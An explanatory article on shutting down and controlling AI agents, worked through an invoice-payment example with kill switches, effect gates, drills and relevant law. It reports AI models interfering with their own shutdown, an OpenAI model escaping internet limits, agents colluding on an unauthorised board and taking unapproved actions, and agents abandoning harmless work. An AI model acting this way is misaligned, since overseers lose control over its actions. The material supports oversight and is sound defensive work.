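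ETN, a Finnish technology news site, reports that the security company Check Point recommends different responses depending on why an agent misbehaves. If an attacker has taken over the agent, software should stop it immediately, because people react too slowly. Check Point considers it much more common for an agent to pursue its own task too hard, for instance by deleting files that are in its way, and recommends steering such an agent to a safe alternative. In the company's own research tests, steering prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and agents completed almost as many tasks as they did without any protection. Check Point also warns that people may try to get around controls that interrupt work too readily.

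Other results mostly agree. *Environment Steering* (2026) gave agents corrective feedback before their actions took effect. On four benchmarks, the attack success rate fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%, and task success rose by up to 12.7% compared with no defence. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that agents completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks when a defence ended the run on detecting an attack, while feedback helped them finish those tasks.

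Redirection fails if the check is too strict or the agent gives up. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), 91.7% of the conversations in which one checker blocked a call still ended safely. A stricter checker never approved the authorised call in 101 harmless conversations, and 100 of those conversations failed. *AgentGuard* (2026) examined 300 runs of a coding agent with guardrails. In 55 of them, the agent left harmless, feasible work undone after an intervention.

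A single refused call rarely shows whether an agent is mistaken or under an attacker's control, so the invoice system should use both methods. If a payer requests $1,240 when the ledger shows $930, the gate can refuse and return the correct amount. After a third refusal on the same invoice, the breaker suspends the payer. A hijacked payer gains nothing from refused payments, but the explanations could help an attacker learn the rules, so they should contain only what an honest payer needs to correct its request. The controller should suspend a payer the first time it tries to pay an unknown bank account, because no correction by the payer would be enough.

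## Emergency shutdown of the whole system

A circuit breaker suspends only the agents, tools or links that a rule connects with a fault. When nobody knows which agents are at fault, or the fault has already reached most of them, the company needs an emergency shutdown, popularly called a kill switch, which deliberately stops the whole system or a large part of it. The shutdown must work without any agent's cooperation, because some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments.

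### Nine steps and the reasons for their order

At 14:00, clerks discover that an update has made workers misread amounts in foreign currencies, and the company orders a shutdown. The company does not end the workers' processes until the sixth step.

| Step | In the invoice system | Why at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Close the effect gate | The gate refuses all new ledger writes, e-mails and payments | One command stops every outward effect that passes through the gate |
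| 2. Block new agents | The controller refuses new sub-agents, and the computers refuse to start agent processes | The later steps need a list of agents that does not grow |
| 3. Revoke credentials | The controller cancels each worker's permissions, then those of its sub-agents | A worker that still had authority could give its sub-agent a new token |
| 4. Cut network and model access | Workers lose every connection except the one the controller uses | This blocks paths around the gate, but earlier steps needed the network |
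| 5. Save evidence | The controller copies logs, prompts, queues and the contents of memory | Agents can now do little to alter the evidence, and ending a process erases its memory |
| 6. End processes | The computers end every worker and sub-agent | Nothing needs the processes any more |
| 7. Clear queues, timers and restarts | The controller removes anything that could start work later | A running agent could have refilled an emptied queue |
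| 8. Reconcile effects | The controller compares what the gate released with what happened | The records have stopped changing |
| 9. Confirm from outside records | The company checks with the bank, the mail server and the model vendor | The controller's own records may be incomplete |

Closing the gate takes about one second, during which ten outward effects go through. If the controller instead began by ending the 20 workers, one every two seconds, the first would cause one more effect before stopping, the second two, and the last 20, for a total of 210. If the controller ended the workers in random order, an average of 63 of these effects would be payments, together worth up to $126,000.

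With the gate closed, the agents can still read records, write to each other and use any credential that works without the gate. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to consider every kind of access an agent has. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, such access includes API keys (passwords that programs use), OAuth grants, SSH keys for logging in to other computers, and sessions that are already open. A controller that cancels only its own tokens would leave most of these working.

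Cutting off access to the model prevents an agent from planning its next step, but the harness can still carry out a tool call that the model has already chosen. A model that runs on the agent's own computer needs no network connection, so it stops only when its process ends.

Saving evidence can take minutes. The computers can freeze the processes while the controller copies their memory, and the delay causes no further outside effects through the gate because it is closed. If the company suspects that an agent has found a way around the gate, it should end the processes at once, even though some evidence will be lost.

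Many servers also run a supervisor, a program that restarts any process that ends unexpectedly. The block in step 2 has to cover supervisors, or they would restart the workers moments after step 6. Step 7 removes stored instructions that would start workers later, such as a timer set for midnight. The controller should move queued jobs into storage instead of deleting them, because it needs them to work out which invoices are unfinished.

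A failed step should not delay the next one. If an outside service does not respond to a request to cancel a token, the controller should log the failure, continue with the next step, and retry later.

### Reconciling effects and confirming the stop

When the gate closes, some payments are already on their way. If the bank takes two seconds to confirm a payment, about six are in progress at any moment, worth up to $12,000. Each has a reference number, which the controller can use to ask the bank what happened. If the bank has made the payment, the controller completes the ledger entry. If the bank has definitely refused it, the invoice remains unpaid. If the bank can't yet tell, the controller must leave the case open and must not retry the payment.

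The final check on a shutdown uses records that neither the agents nor the controller wrote. The bank's list of payments and the mail server's log should show nothing new from the system. The model vendor's usage record is also useful, because an agent that is still running will probably keep using tokens.

How long the company must watch depends on how often a leftover agent would act. If one acted at random about once every 20 minutes, the chance of seeing nothing from it for *t* minutes would be e^(−*t*/20). That chance falls to about 5% after an hour, so an hour without activity is fairly good evidence that no such agent remains. A job scheduled for next week would show no activity during that hour, so the company can find it only by searching the queues and timers.

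### Immediate and controlled stops

Machine designers face a similar choice between stopping at once and stopping in an orderly way. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. For agents, the nearest equivalent of electrical power is the authority to affect things outside the system.

| Category | What happens to a machine | Equivalent in the invoice system |
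|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | The workers lose all authority immediately |
| 1 | It stops under power and then loses power | The workers have a short time to finish and then lose all authority |
| 2 | It stops under power and keeps its power | The workers pause but keep their authority |

The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Category 1 exists because losing power suddenly can be dangerous. A crane that lifts scrap metal with an electromagnet, for instance, drops its load if the magnet loses power.

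A controlled stop of the invoice system might give workers 30 seconds to finish. If the gate stays open during this time, they can cause up to 10 × 30 = 300 more outward effects, including 90 payments worth up to $180,000. Workers that only complete their current action would cause far fewer, but a company that orders an emergency shutdown can't assume they will do only that.

An immediate cut avoids those effects but can leave a payment made but not recorded. Suppose the gate has sent $930 to the stationery supplier, and the shutdown breaks the connection to the bank before the confirmation arrives. The money has gone, but the ledger still shows the invoice as unpaid. The gate should therefore log each payment before sending it and add a second note when the bank confirms it. After the shutdown, the controller needs to check only the logged payments that lack a second note.

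The company can get most of the benefit of both methods by closing the gate to new effects while leaving the gate program running. The gate can then receive the bank's replies and complete the records of the six payments in progress. Meanwhile, the workers can use their 30 seconds to save notes on unfinished cases, but they cannot send another payment through the gate. If an attacker may control the workers, the company should skip the grace period, because the notes would be unreliable and the workers could use the time to look for a way around the gate.

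### How orphans arise and how to stop them

On most operating systems, ending a program does not end the programs it has started. If the controller ends matcher 2 while sub-agents 2a and 2b are comparing orders, both keep running as orphans. A tool call can become an orphan too. If an agent asks another company's service for a report and is then shut down, the service will probably still finish the report.

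In a recursive shutdown, the controller stops an agent, every agent it started, every agent those started, and so on. The controller should first go down the tree, forbidding each agent to start others and listing its sub-agents. Once the list is complete, it can end them in any order. If it ended a sub-agent while the parent could still start agents, the parent might assume the sub-agent had crashed and start a replacement.

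The difference matters most when agents multiply quickly. Reid and colleagues include agent populations that replicate among the multi-agent failures that resemble older concerns in AI safety. Let *N* be the number of running agents, *g* the number of new agents each one starts per second, and *k* the number the controller can stop per second. The population then changes at the rate

d*N*/d*t* = *gN* − *k*,

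so it shrinks only if *N* is smaller than *k*/*g*. If each agent starts another every ten seconds (*g* = 0.1) and the controller can stop five a second (*k* = 5), the threshold is 50 agents.

| Agents at the start | Time to stop them all if they can start others | Time if the controller first blocks new agents |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | About 16 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 60 | Never | 12 seconds |

If 40 agents are running when shutdown begins, the controller has to stop about 80, because another 40 appear while it works. If 60 are running, new agents appear faster than the controller can stop them.

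A population cap limits how many agents may exist at once. Here, a cap of 40 would keep the population below the threshold, so the controller could stop every agent even if the block on new agents failed. The computers should enforce the cap themselves by limiting the number of processes, since an agent might start a helper without registering it.

Time limits stop orphans the controller does not know about. If the computers end every agent process ten minutes after it starts, an unregistered sub-agent can't run any longer than that. As with leases, a sub-agent's deadline must be no later than the deadline of the agent that started it.

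It also helps to run a worker and everything it starts inside one container, a closed-off part of a computer, because the computer can end the whole container at once without a list of what is inside. These methods don't stop the report at the other company's service, which only that service can cancel.

### What agent frameworks do after a stop command

Most developers don't write all this themselves. They use a framework with built-in commands to pause, cancel or time out a run, which here means one execution of a task. Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, tested these commands in *Stop Means Stop*, a single-author preprint of July 2026. He argues that people who use such commands reasonably expect four things:

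- While a run waits for a person's approval, none of the actions that the pause should hold back takes effect.
- An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
- When a run resumes after a pause, each action takes effect at most once.
- Once the framework has reported that a run was cancelled or timed out, none of its actions takes effect.

Khan defines an action as taking effect when the tool can no longer undo it by itself, such as when the tool hands over an e-mail for delivery. The frameworks' documentation implies these four conditions but does not formally guarantee them, so he describes the failures as a mismatch with expectations and leaves the developers to decide which are bugs.

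The main tests used no AI model. Khan wrote small programs in which ordinary functions replaced the agents and each outward effect was a line in a log. He decided beforehand what would count as a failure. Because nothing in the programs was random, any failure came from the framework.

| Framework | Effect during an approval pause | Effect repeated after resuming | Effect after a reported cancellation | Effect after a reported timeout |
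|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | No, but it reports the timeout only after the effect |

The cancellation column matters most for an emergency shutdown. All six frameworks could report a cancellation and still let a tool's action take effect afterwards. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread, which keeps running independently of the main program. Three of the five also passed a test with tools that Python could interrupt. In LangGraph.js, which runs on JavaScript, even an ordinary tool finished its action after the cancellation. Someone who sees "cancelled" therefore can't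 tell whether the last payment went out.

Some failures are avoidable. The OpenAI framework rejects a time limit on a tool that it cannot interrupt, so a developer learns of the problem before anything runs. Khan also tested Temporal, which records each completed step so that work can resume after a crash. Temporal prevented repeated effects but not effects during a pause. After a cancellation, a tool stopped in time only if it sent regular heartbeats, because Temporal delivers cancellations through them.

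### How an action gets through an approval pause

The failure during approval pauses happens because the system runs several actions in parallel. Suppose one branch of a step asks a clerk to approve a letter while another pays an invoice. The approval request pauses only its own branch, so the invoice is already paid by the time the clerk can reject the whole step. A faster decision would not help, because the payment finishes before the clerk can answer.

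Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find when this failure occurs. All 577 effects that ran in the same step as the approval request, in parallel with it, occurred during the pause. None of the 331 effects in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the approval on the same path. A developer can therefore avoid this particular failure by placing the approval directly before the action it protects.

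He then measured how often live models triggered the failure. He ran each of four models 300 times across three tasks, which he had selected because they were likely to trigger it.

| Model | Runs with an effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

Whenever a model requested the consequential action together with a harmless one, the consequential action took effect during the pause. This happened every time largely because Khan's program put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. The 215 runs show that real models can trigger the failure in a system built this way, but not how often it would happen in a system with better-placed approvals. Also, more than half of the cases came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

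On ordinary tasks, the models mostly requested one change at a time. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service for a shop and an airline. In 71 of those turns, the model requested at least one action that changed something, and it never requested a lookup in the same turn. GPT-4o requested two or more changes in 9 of its 52 such turns, and Claude never requested more than one.

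The task seems to matter as much as the model. GPT-4o requested both changes together in all 500 runs when Khan gave it five kinds of job with two independent changes, such as releasing software and notifying the team. The invoice system has similar jobs, such as a matcher correcting the ledger and sending a letter to the supplier. About 40% of the shop tasks in τ-bench and 30% of the airline tasks need at least two changes.

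All of these frequencies are for approval pauses. The preprint shows that actions can still take effect after a cancellation, but not how often this happens. Thirteen public reports of related failures give the preprint some outside support. Two of them are about cancellation, including one in which a LlamaIndex run continued to the end after someone had cancelled it. None of the 13 describes an action that took effect while a person was deciding whether to approve it.

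### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every tool must ask before it acts. Each request names the run and a key that identifies the action, and the key stays the same if the framework repeats the action. SoundGate then goes through these checks:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If this action has already had permission, refuse it as a duplicate.
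3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, allow it.

The first check enforces a cancellation. A tool on a separate thread may keep calculating after the stop, but SoundGate refuses its request to act. SoundGate can also save each permission and cancellation to disk before answering. When Khan killed and restarted the program, it still refused actions from cancelled runs. If a tool can't reach SoundGate, it doesn't act. The gate in the invoice system needs to keep the same records on disk, or restarting it during a shutdown would reopen it.

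SoundGate cancels one run at a time. If 20 workers each had five invoices open, and each invoice were a run, shutting down the system would take 100 commands. A single switch that blocks every run would be quicker and would not need a complete list of runs.

In the 1,200 live runs, no action took effect during a pause once every action had to pass through SoundGate. The design nearly guarantees this result, and Khan was testing his own product. The test on legitimate work is more informative. In 20 τ-bench conversations, SoundGate allowed all 20 changes the agent requested, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds each, and the conversations took about 37 seconds with or without it.

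Saving to disk makes SoundGate slower. With one client, it handled 124 requests a second at a median of about 10 milliseconds each, and with 128 clients it handled about 12,000 a second. Even 124 a second is 12 times what the invoice system needs. Connecting each framework took only about 20 to 40 lines of code, but Khan considers the main effort to be finding every tool in a company's software that can affect the outside world.

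That search matters because SoundGate depends on complete mediation, meaning that every tool action must pass through it. A single tool that can act without SoundGate's approval defeats it, like the bank credential left among the order files. Khan therefore also configured Linux so that a tool's process could connect only to SoundGate. A tool that a developer had forgotten to connect to SoundGate then failed with an error instead of acting without approval. The network rules do not cover files or memory that the tool shares with other programs, so he restricted those separately. He also checked SoundGate's decision logic with mathematical proofs and exhaustive tests. Together with random testing, these exposed two mistakes, which he corrected. The proofs apply to a model of the logic, not to the whole program.

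SoundGate cannot recall an action it has already allowed, so a company that uses it still has to reconcile its records after a shutdown.

### Official advice and commercial kill switches

The NCSC published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which agents took unapproved actions. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that a government-backed assessment in July found 19 cases, across 10 test runs, in which agents took actions involving real people or organisations. The most serious was a failed attempt to attack an open-source software project.

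The NCSC's interim advice tells organisations to keep an emergency shutdown capability for agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting the agents' access to the network and the model. The NCSC also warns against relying only on safeguards built into a model or framework, which fits Khan's results. It recommends running agents, their supporting systems and the models separately where possible. This makes a shutdown easier because the organisation can cut the connection to the model without losing its logs. The NCSC plans to replace the interim advice with formal guidance.

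Security companies have begun to sell kill switches for AI agents. The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* reports that CrowdStrike introduced one on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring agents. An authorised administrator has to trigger it. CrowdStrike announced the product as available immediately, but one important part is not yet available.

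| Function | Status at launch |
|---|---|
| Stop an agent at the gateway that carries its traffic to and from the model | Available |
| Stop the agent on the computer where it runs | Planned "soon" |
| Prevent the agent from starting again on selected computers | Available |
| Cut off the agent's access to the company network | Available |
| Record each action in an audit log | Available |

In a second announcement, CrowdStrike criticises tools that only watch the network, because agents act on the computers where they run and a local model may produce no network traffic. Until CrowdStrike adds the planned function, the same argument applies to stopping an agent at the gateway. An agent with a local model could continue to change files on its own computer, and blocking a restart would not help because the agent would never have stopped.

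Of the nine steps, the product helps with blocking new agents and cutting network and model access, and will later help with ending processes. It does not replace an effect gate or reconcile payments. The launch announcement gives no figures for how fast the switch works and does not mention sub-agents or queued jobs. The product has almost no track record. Earlier in 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that a CrowdStrike representative said the company did not yet have a kill switch in the form customers might expect.

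Other companies offer similar products. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, Straiker's product can suspend an agent or withdraw its access to particular tools, and JetStream Security's can disable one agent without affecting the others. Trust3 AI's can also act automatically, as a circuit breaker, when an agent's security score falls below a threshold.

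Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews (*CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*) that stopping an agent is the easy part, and that the hard parts are knowing which agent to stop, stopping it in time, and proving afterwards what it did. Shutting down the whole system removes the need to identify the agent, but it also stops all the useful work. In the invoice system, 10,800 invoices would pile up in an hour.

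## Who may stop the system, how the stop is tested and how work resumes

An emergency shutdown delays 10,800 invoices an hour, so anyone who suspects a fault has a reason to wait for someone else to decide. A company can shorten that wait by deciding in advance who may stop which parts of the system.

In September 2026, an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and there was confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. In the same amount of time, the invoice system would cause 90,000 outward effects, including 27,000 payments worth up to $54 million.

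### Who may stop what

Many people should be able to order a small stop, and only a few a large one. Restarting should need more approval than stopping.

| What stops | Who may order it | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, or one supplier's invoices | Any clerk | A second clerk |
| All payments | Any supervisor on duty | The head of accounts |
| The whole system | Any one of five named people | The heads of accounts and IT together |

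After a mistaken restart, the system can send money that the company never recovers, which is worse than the delayed invoices a mistaken stop causes. This reasoning is weaker where stopping is itself dangerous, as with patient monitoring. In those cases, whoever orders the stop also needs a backup to switch to.

Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal argued at a government technology conference that employees responsible for an agent need their own way to stop it (MeriTalk, *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, 2026). These employees are often the first to notice when the agent misbehaves.

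Software can also have the power to stop jobs. In November 2026 OpenAI announced *Control Room*, which can stop any model job in its research infrastructure. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that the software that runs the model checks each job's identifier with Control Room before producing output. After a stop order, Control Room refuses the job's requests. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores recent approvals. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request.

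A second model watches the training of advanced models and can order a stop through Control Room, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The invoice company could also safely give a monitor the power to stop work but not restart it, because the monitor could then cause delays but not trigger payments.

The effect gate would still be needed alongside Control Room. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a research process may keep running after the stop, although it gets no more output from the model. That process could still carry out an action the model had already chosen. OpenAI has published no independent test results or count of false alarms.

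### One person or several

Suppose each of the five named people can respond within a minute 70% of the time, and each orders one needless shutdown every two years. If they act independently, the company can compare three arrangements:

| Who can shut the system down | Chance that nobody can within a minute | Needless shutdowns a year | Accounts an attacker must steal to misuse the power |
|---|---|---|---|
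| One person | 30% | 0.5 | That person's |
| Any one of five | 0.2% | 2.5 | Any one of five |
| Any two of five together | 3% | Close to 0 | Any two of five |

A needless one-hour shutdown delays 10,800 invoices, and the workers need about five hours to clear the backlog. If a real fault continues for ten extra minutes because nobody is available, up to $3.6 million in payments goes out. The invoice company should therefore let any one of the five stop the system alone. Requiring two people to agree suits a system whose sudden stop could injure someone.

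The 0.2% is optimistic because all five people may be asleep at once. In its readiness questions, the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asks whether anyone would be paged within the hour on a Saturday. A rota helps, and so does a rule for when nobody answers. According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts is to pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

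Thirty minutes is too long for the invoice system, which could pay out $10.8 million in that time. A two-minute limit would reduce this to $720,000. The company should apply the rule only to severe alerts, because the alarm described in the monitoring section goes off falsely 36 times an hour and would otherwise halt payments all day.

### How to run a shutdown drill

In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire carried a proposal for stand-down drills. In each drill, an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer access any system and has stopped all activity. The proposal would give agents no system access until the organisation is sure they will stop. It would also require testing them as a team. Stopping one agent alone would not show whether another would carry on its work. In the July attack on Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to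 work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) also recommends drills. This voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but it says that companies deploying such agents may use it too.

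For the invoice system, a drill could go as follows:

1. **Choose a busy time.** The company picks a morning at the end of the month, when queues are long. The workers can clear the backlog from a ten-minute stop in about 50 minutes.
2. **Plant some leftovers.** Testers start an unregistered sub-agent, set a job to run five minutes after the order, and leave one credential active that works only on a test account.
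3. **Give the order without warning the agents.** Testers keep the drill out of any calendar, mailbox or file that agents can read. Agents that knew of it might finish their work early and make the stop look cleaner than it would normally be.
4. **Find the last outward effect.** The time comes from the bank's and mail server's records. Testers must first compare the clocks, because a bank clock that is five seconds slow would hide five seconds of activity.
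5. **Look for survivors.** Testers try every old credential on a harmless request, list the processes on every computer, and check whether anything is still using the model.
6. **Check linked systems.** They search for scheduled payments, queued e-mails and unfinished jobs at other companies.
7. **Restart by the normal procedure.** This tests the restart as well as the stop.

A drill needs pass marks that the company sets beforehand. Here is an invented result:

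| Measure | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the order to the last effect | 5 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Effects after the order | 20 | 17 |
| Orphans found, apart from the planted one | 0 | 0 |
| Records still inconsistent after ten minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Planted leftovers found | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The gate let ten effects through in the second it took to close, and six payments already on their way reached the bank. The seventeenth effect was an e-mail that had been waiting in the mail server's queue. The drill stayed within the limit on the number of effects but exceeded the time limit. If the company had measured only the number of effects, it would have missed a queue that might hold hundreds of e-mails on another day.

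Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military systems, warns that averages can hide late stops. If a system takes two seconds to stop in 29 drills and ten minutes in one, the average is 22 seconds, which would pass a 30-second limit. The company should also report the slowest stop.

### What a run of successful drills proves

If the company runs 30 independent drills and all succeed, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 9.5%, by the same calculation as for the 60 test invoices. A stop that fails one time in twenty would still pass all 30 drills 21% of the time.

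In general, *n* drills without a failure put the upper limit at

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Drills without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

With one failure in 30 drills, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 15%, and the number of drills needed to show a rate below 1% rises to about 470.

At one drill a week, 299 drills take almost six years, and the system will change in that time. Eurasia Review recommends a new assessment whenever the model, tools, permissions or delegation change. Strictly, the drill count must restart after each such change.

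A company can get more evidence by running automated drills on a copy of the system. At ten minutes each, 299 drills take about 50 hours, so the company could repeat them after every update. Automated drills test the software, but live drills are needed to test the real bank and the people who give the order. A few live drills a year can reveal a missing telephone number, but they cannot prove a low failure rate.

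### Why calm drills can mislead

The confidence limit applies only to conditions like those in the drills. Suppose the stop fails 1% of the time in calm conditions and 30% of the time when the network is overloaded, and half of all emergencies involve an overload. The failure rate in emergencies is then 15.5%, no matter how many drills have succeeded in calm conditions.

A drill that begins with the order also leaves out the time before it, which is the slowest part of most emergencies. At OpenAI, two and a half hours passed after the reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Eurasia Review reports that the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during a test on 28 July, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That was reasonable for a research test, but the invoice system would cause 36,000 effects in an hour.

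Some drills should begin with a planted fault that staff don't know about, such as a batch of wrong amounts that the gate will never send to the bank. The company can then measure how long people take to notice the fault and agree to stop. But people may be slower in a real emergency, when they fear blame for halting the business without good reason.

Other drills can remove something the company normally relies on. Testers might make the controller unreachable, leave out the person who usually gives the order, or withdraw a permission halfway through a task. Eurasia Review also recommends giving an agent a task it can finish only by exceeding its permissions, and the agent fails the test if it finishes.

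A drill can also be inconclusive, for instance if the bank's records are incomplete. Eurasia Review treats control as unverified in that case and proposes reducing an agent's permissions until the organisation can show that they are justified and enforceable.

### How work resumes

The invoice system was shut down at 14:00 after an update made workers misread foreign currencies. To confirm the cause, the company runs the same saved invoices through the old and new versions with the gate closed. If only the new version misreads them, the company can return to the old one. If the cause remains unclear, clerks should handle every foreign-currency invoice themselves, and the rest of the system should restart only after tests show that the fault does not affect domestic invoices.

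The company then has to correct the ledger before any payer starts, because payers rely on the amounts in it. The bank's list shows which wrong payments went out and need to be recovered.

Every agent gets new credentials, including those that seemed healthy, because an old token copied during the fault could start working again when the gate reopens. The SANS Institute asks how long an organisation would need to replace every credential, and when it last did so "for real rather than on paper". The controller also gives each queued job a new permission, since the old approval may rest on a wrong amount.

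Before agents restart, operators should check that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of the US agencies' guidance, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Work should resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

The restart itself can go in stages, with low limits at first:

| Stage | Speed | Limit per payment | Human review | Clerks needed | Greatest value paid if a new fault takes 181 seconds to stop |
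|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 5% | $500 | Every payment before release | 4.5 | $13,500 |
| Next two hours | 50% | $1,000 | 1 payment in 20 | 2.3 | $271,000 |
| Afterwards | Up to 120% | $2,000 | As usual | As usual | $1.3 million |

The clerks check 540 payments in the first hour. If all are correct, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate for invoices like those checked is below about 0.6%. The sample must include foreign-currency invoices, or the clerks will learn nothing about the original fault.

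A cautious restart makes the backlog larger. After a three-hour shutdown, 32,400 invoices are waiting, and the two slow stages of the restart add about 21,000 more. At 20% above normal speed, the workers need another day to catch up, so clerks should pay the most urgent invoices by hand.

OpenAI also restarted with lower limits after the September incident. The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

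### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them and bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. The EU has postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Paying suppliers is not a listed use. Providers demonstrate compliance through technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The article sets no maximum time for stopping and does not require drills.

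In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. It is a bill, not a law, and Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists it as under deliberation. It would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- it operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million;
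- it offers that system to others, for instance as an online service;
- it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The invoice company would not be covered, because it does not offer a model to others, but its vendor might be.

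Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a smaller measure after certain incidents, including interference with a lawful shutdown instruction and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or technical records. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The bill itself doesn't require regular drills, so a company might not have to prove that its shutdown switch works until there is an emergency.

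A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The Secretary would be the first to review their own order, which offers little protection if the order is mistaken or politically motivated.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the Hugging Face attack in support of the bill. But the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a security test. Lawyers could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left the controlled environment, but the bill's text is unclear on this.

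A Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button", according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order the same month. The Indian Express reports that it sets up an expert panel, which must consider a kill switch for advanced AI systems. Gulf News adds that the panel's recommendations are to cover independent checks of whether such shutoffs work. The order does not itself require companies to install a switch.

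### Disrupted services and unclear authority

A shutdown can harm people and businesses that had no part in the fault. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality or restrict access selectively at that scale.

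More precise controls would reduce such damage. The House bill tells the Secretary to consider slowing the system, limiting individual capabilities, and switching to a backup or an earlier version. Good records also help. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organisation may suspend far more than necessary if it cannot tell how far an incident has spread. Saul (2026), who leads an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises working out beforehand what the organisation can isolate without breaking its live systems, and the consequences of doing nothing.

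Customers can also prepare for an outage. The invoice company could test a second vendor's model and have clerks process some invoices by hand, so that it can still pay urgent bills. Eurasia Review recommends similar practice for military operators, because people who cannot work without an AI system will hesitate to turn it off.

IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should hold the switch when a product has AI built into it. Both need a switch because they control different things. The vendor can stop a faulty model for all its customers but cannot cancel a payment already waiting at the invoice company's bank. The company can close its own effect gate immediately without asking the vendor. The contract should state when the vendor may cut off the model, how much warning it must give and whom it must call. If the vendor acts without warning, the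 company should treat the interruption as a shutdown and reconcile its payments before resuming work.

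## The limits of central control

A company can prepare for its vendor cutting off the model, but its own controller can also fail. It can go down, become overloaded, make mistakes or be taken over by an attacker. Even when it works, it has less information about each case than its agents have, and it cannot control another organisation's agents.

### When the controller is down

A controller that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If the effect gate fails closed during those hours, about 95,000 invoices have to wait. If it fails open, the workers cause about 315,000 unsupervised outward effects, including 95,000 payments worth up to $189 million.

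The usual remedy is to run several copies of the controller. Two copies are risky because, if they lose contact, both may take charge and each may release the last 5,000 euros of the same budget. With three copies and a rule that two must agree, only one side of a broken connection can act. If each copy is down 0.1% of the time and they fail independently, two or more are down at the same time for about 95 seconds a year.

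But the copies run the same code and read the same rules. If a tenth of each copy's downtime comes from causes that affect all three at once, the controller is down for at least 53 minutes a year, and adding more copies doesn't reduce that minimum.

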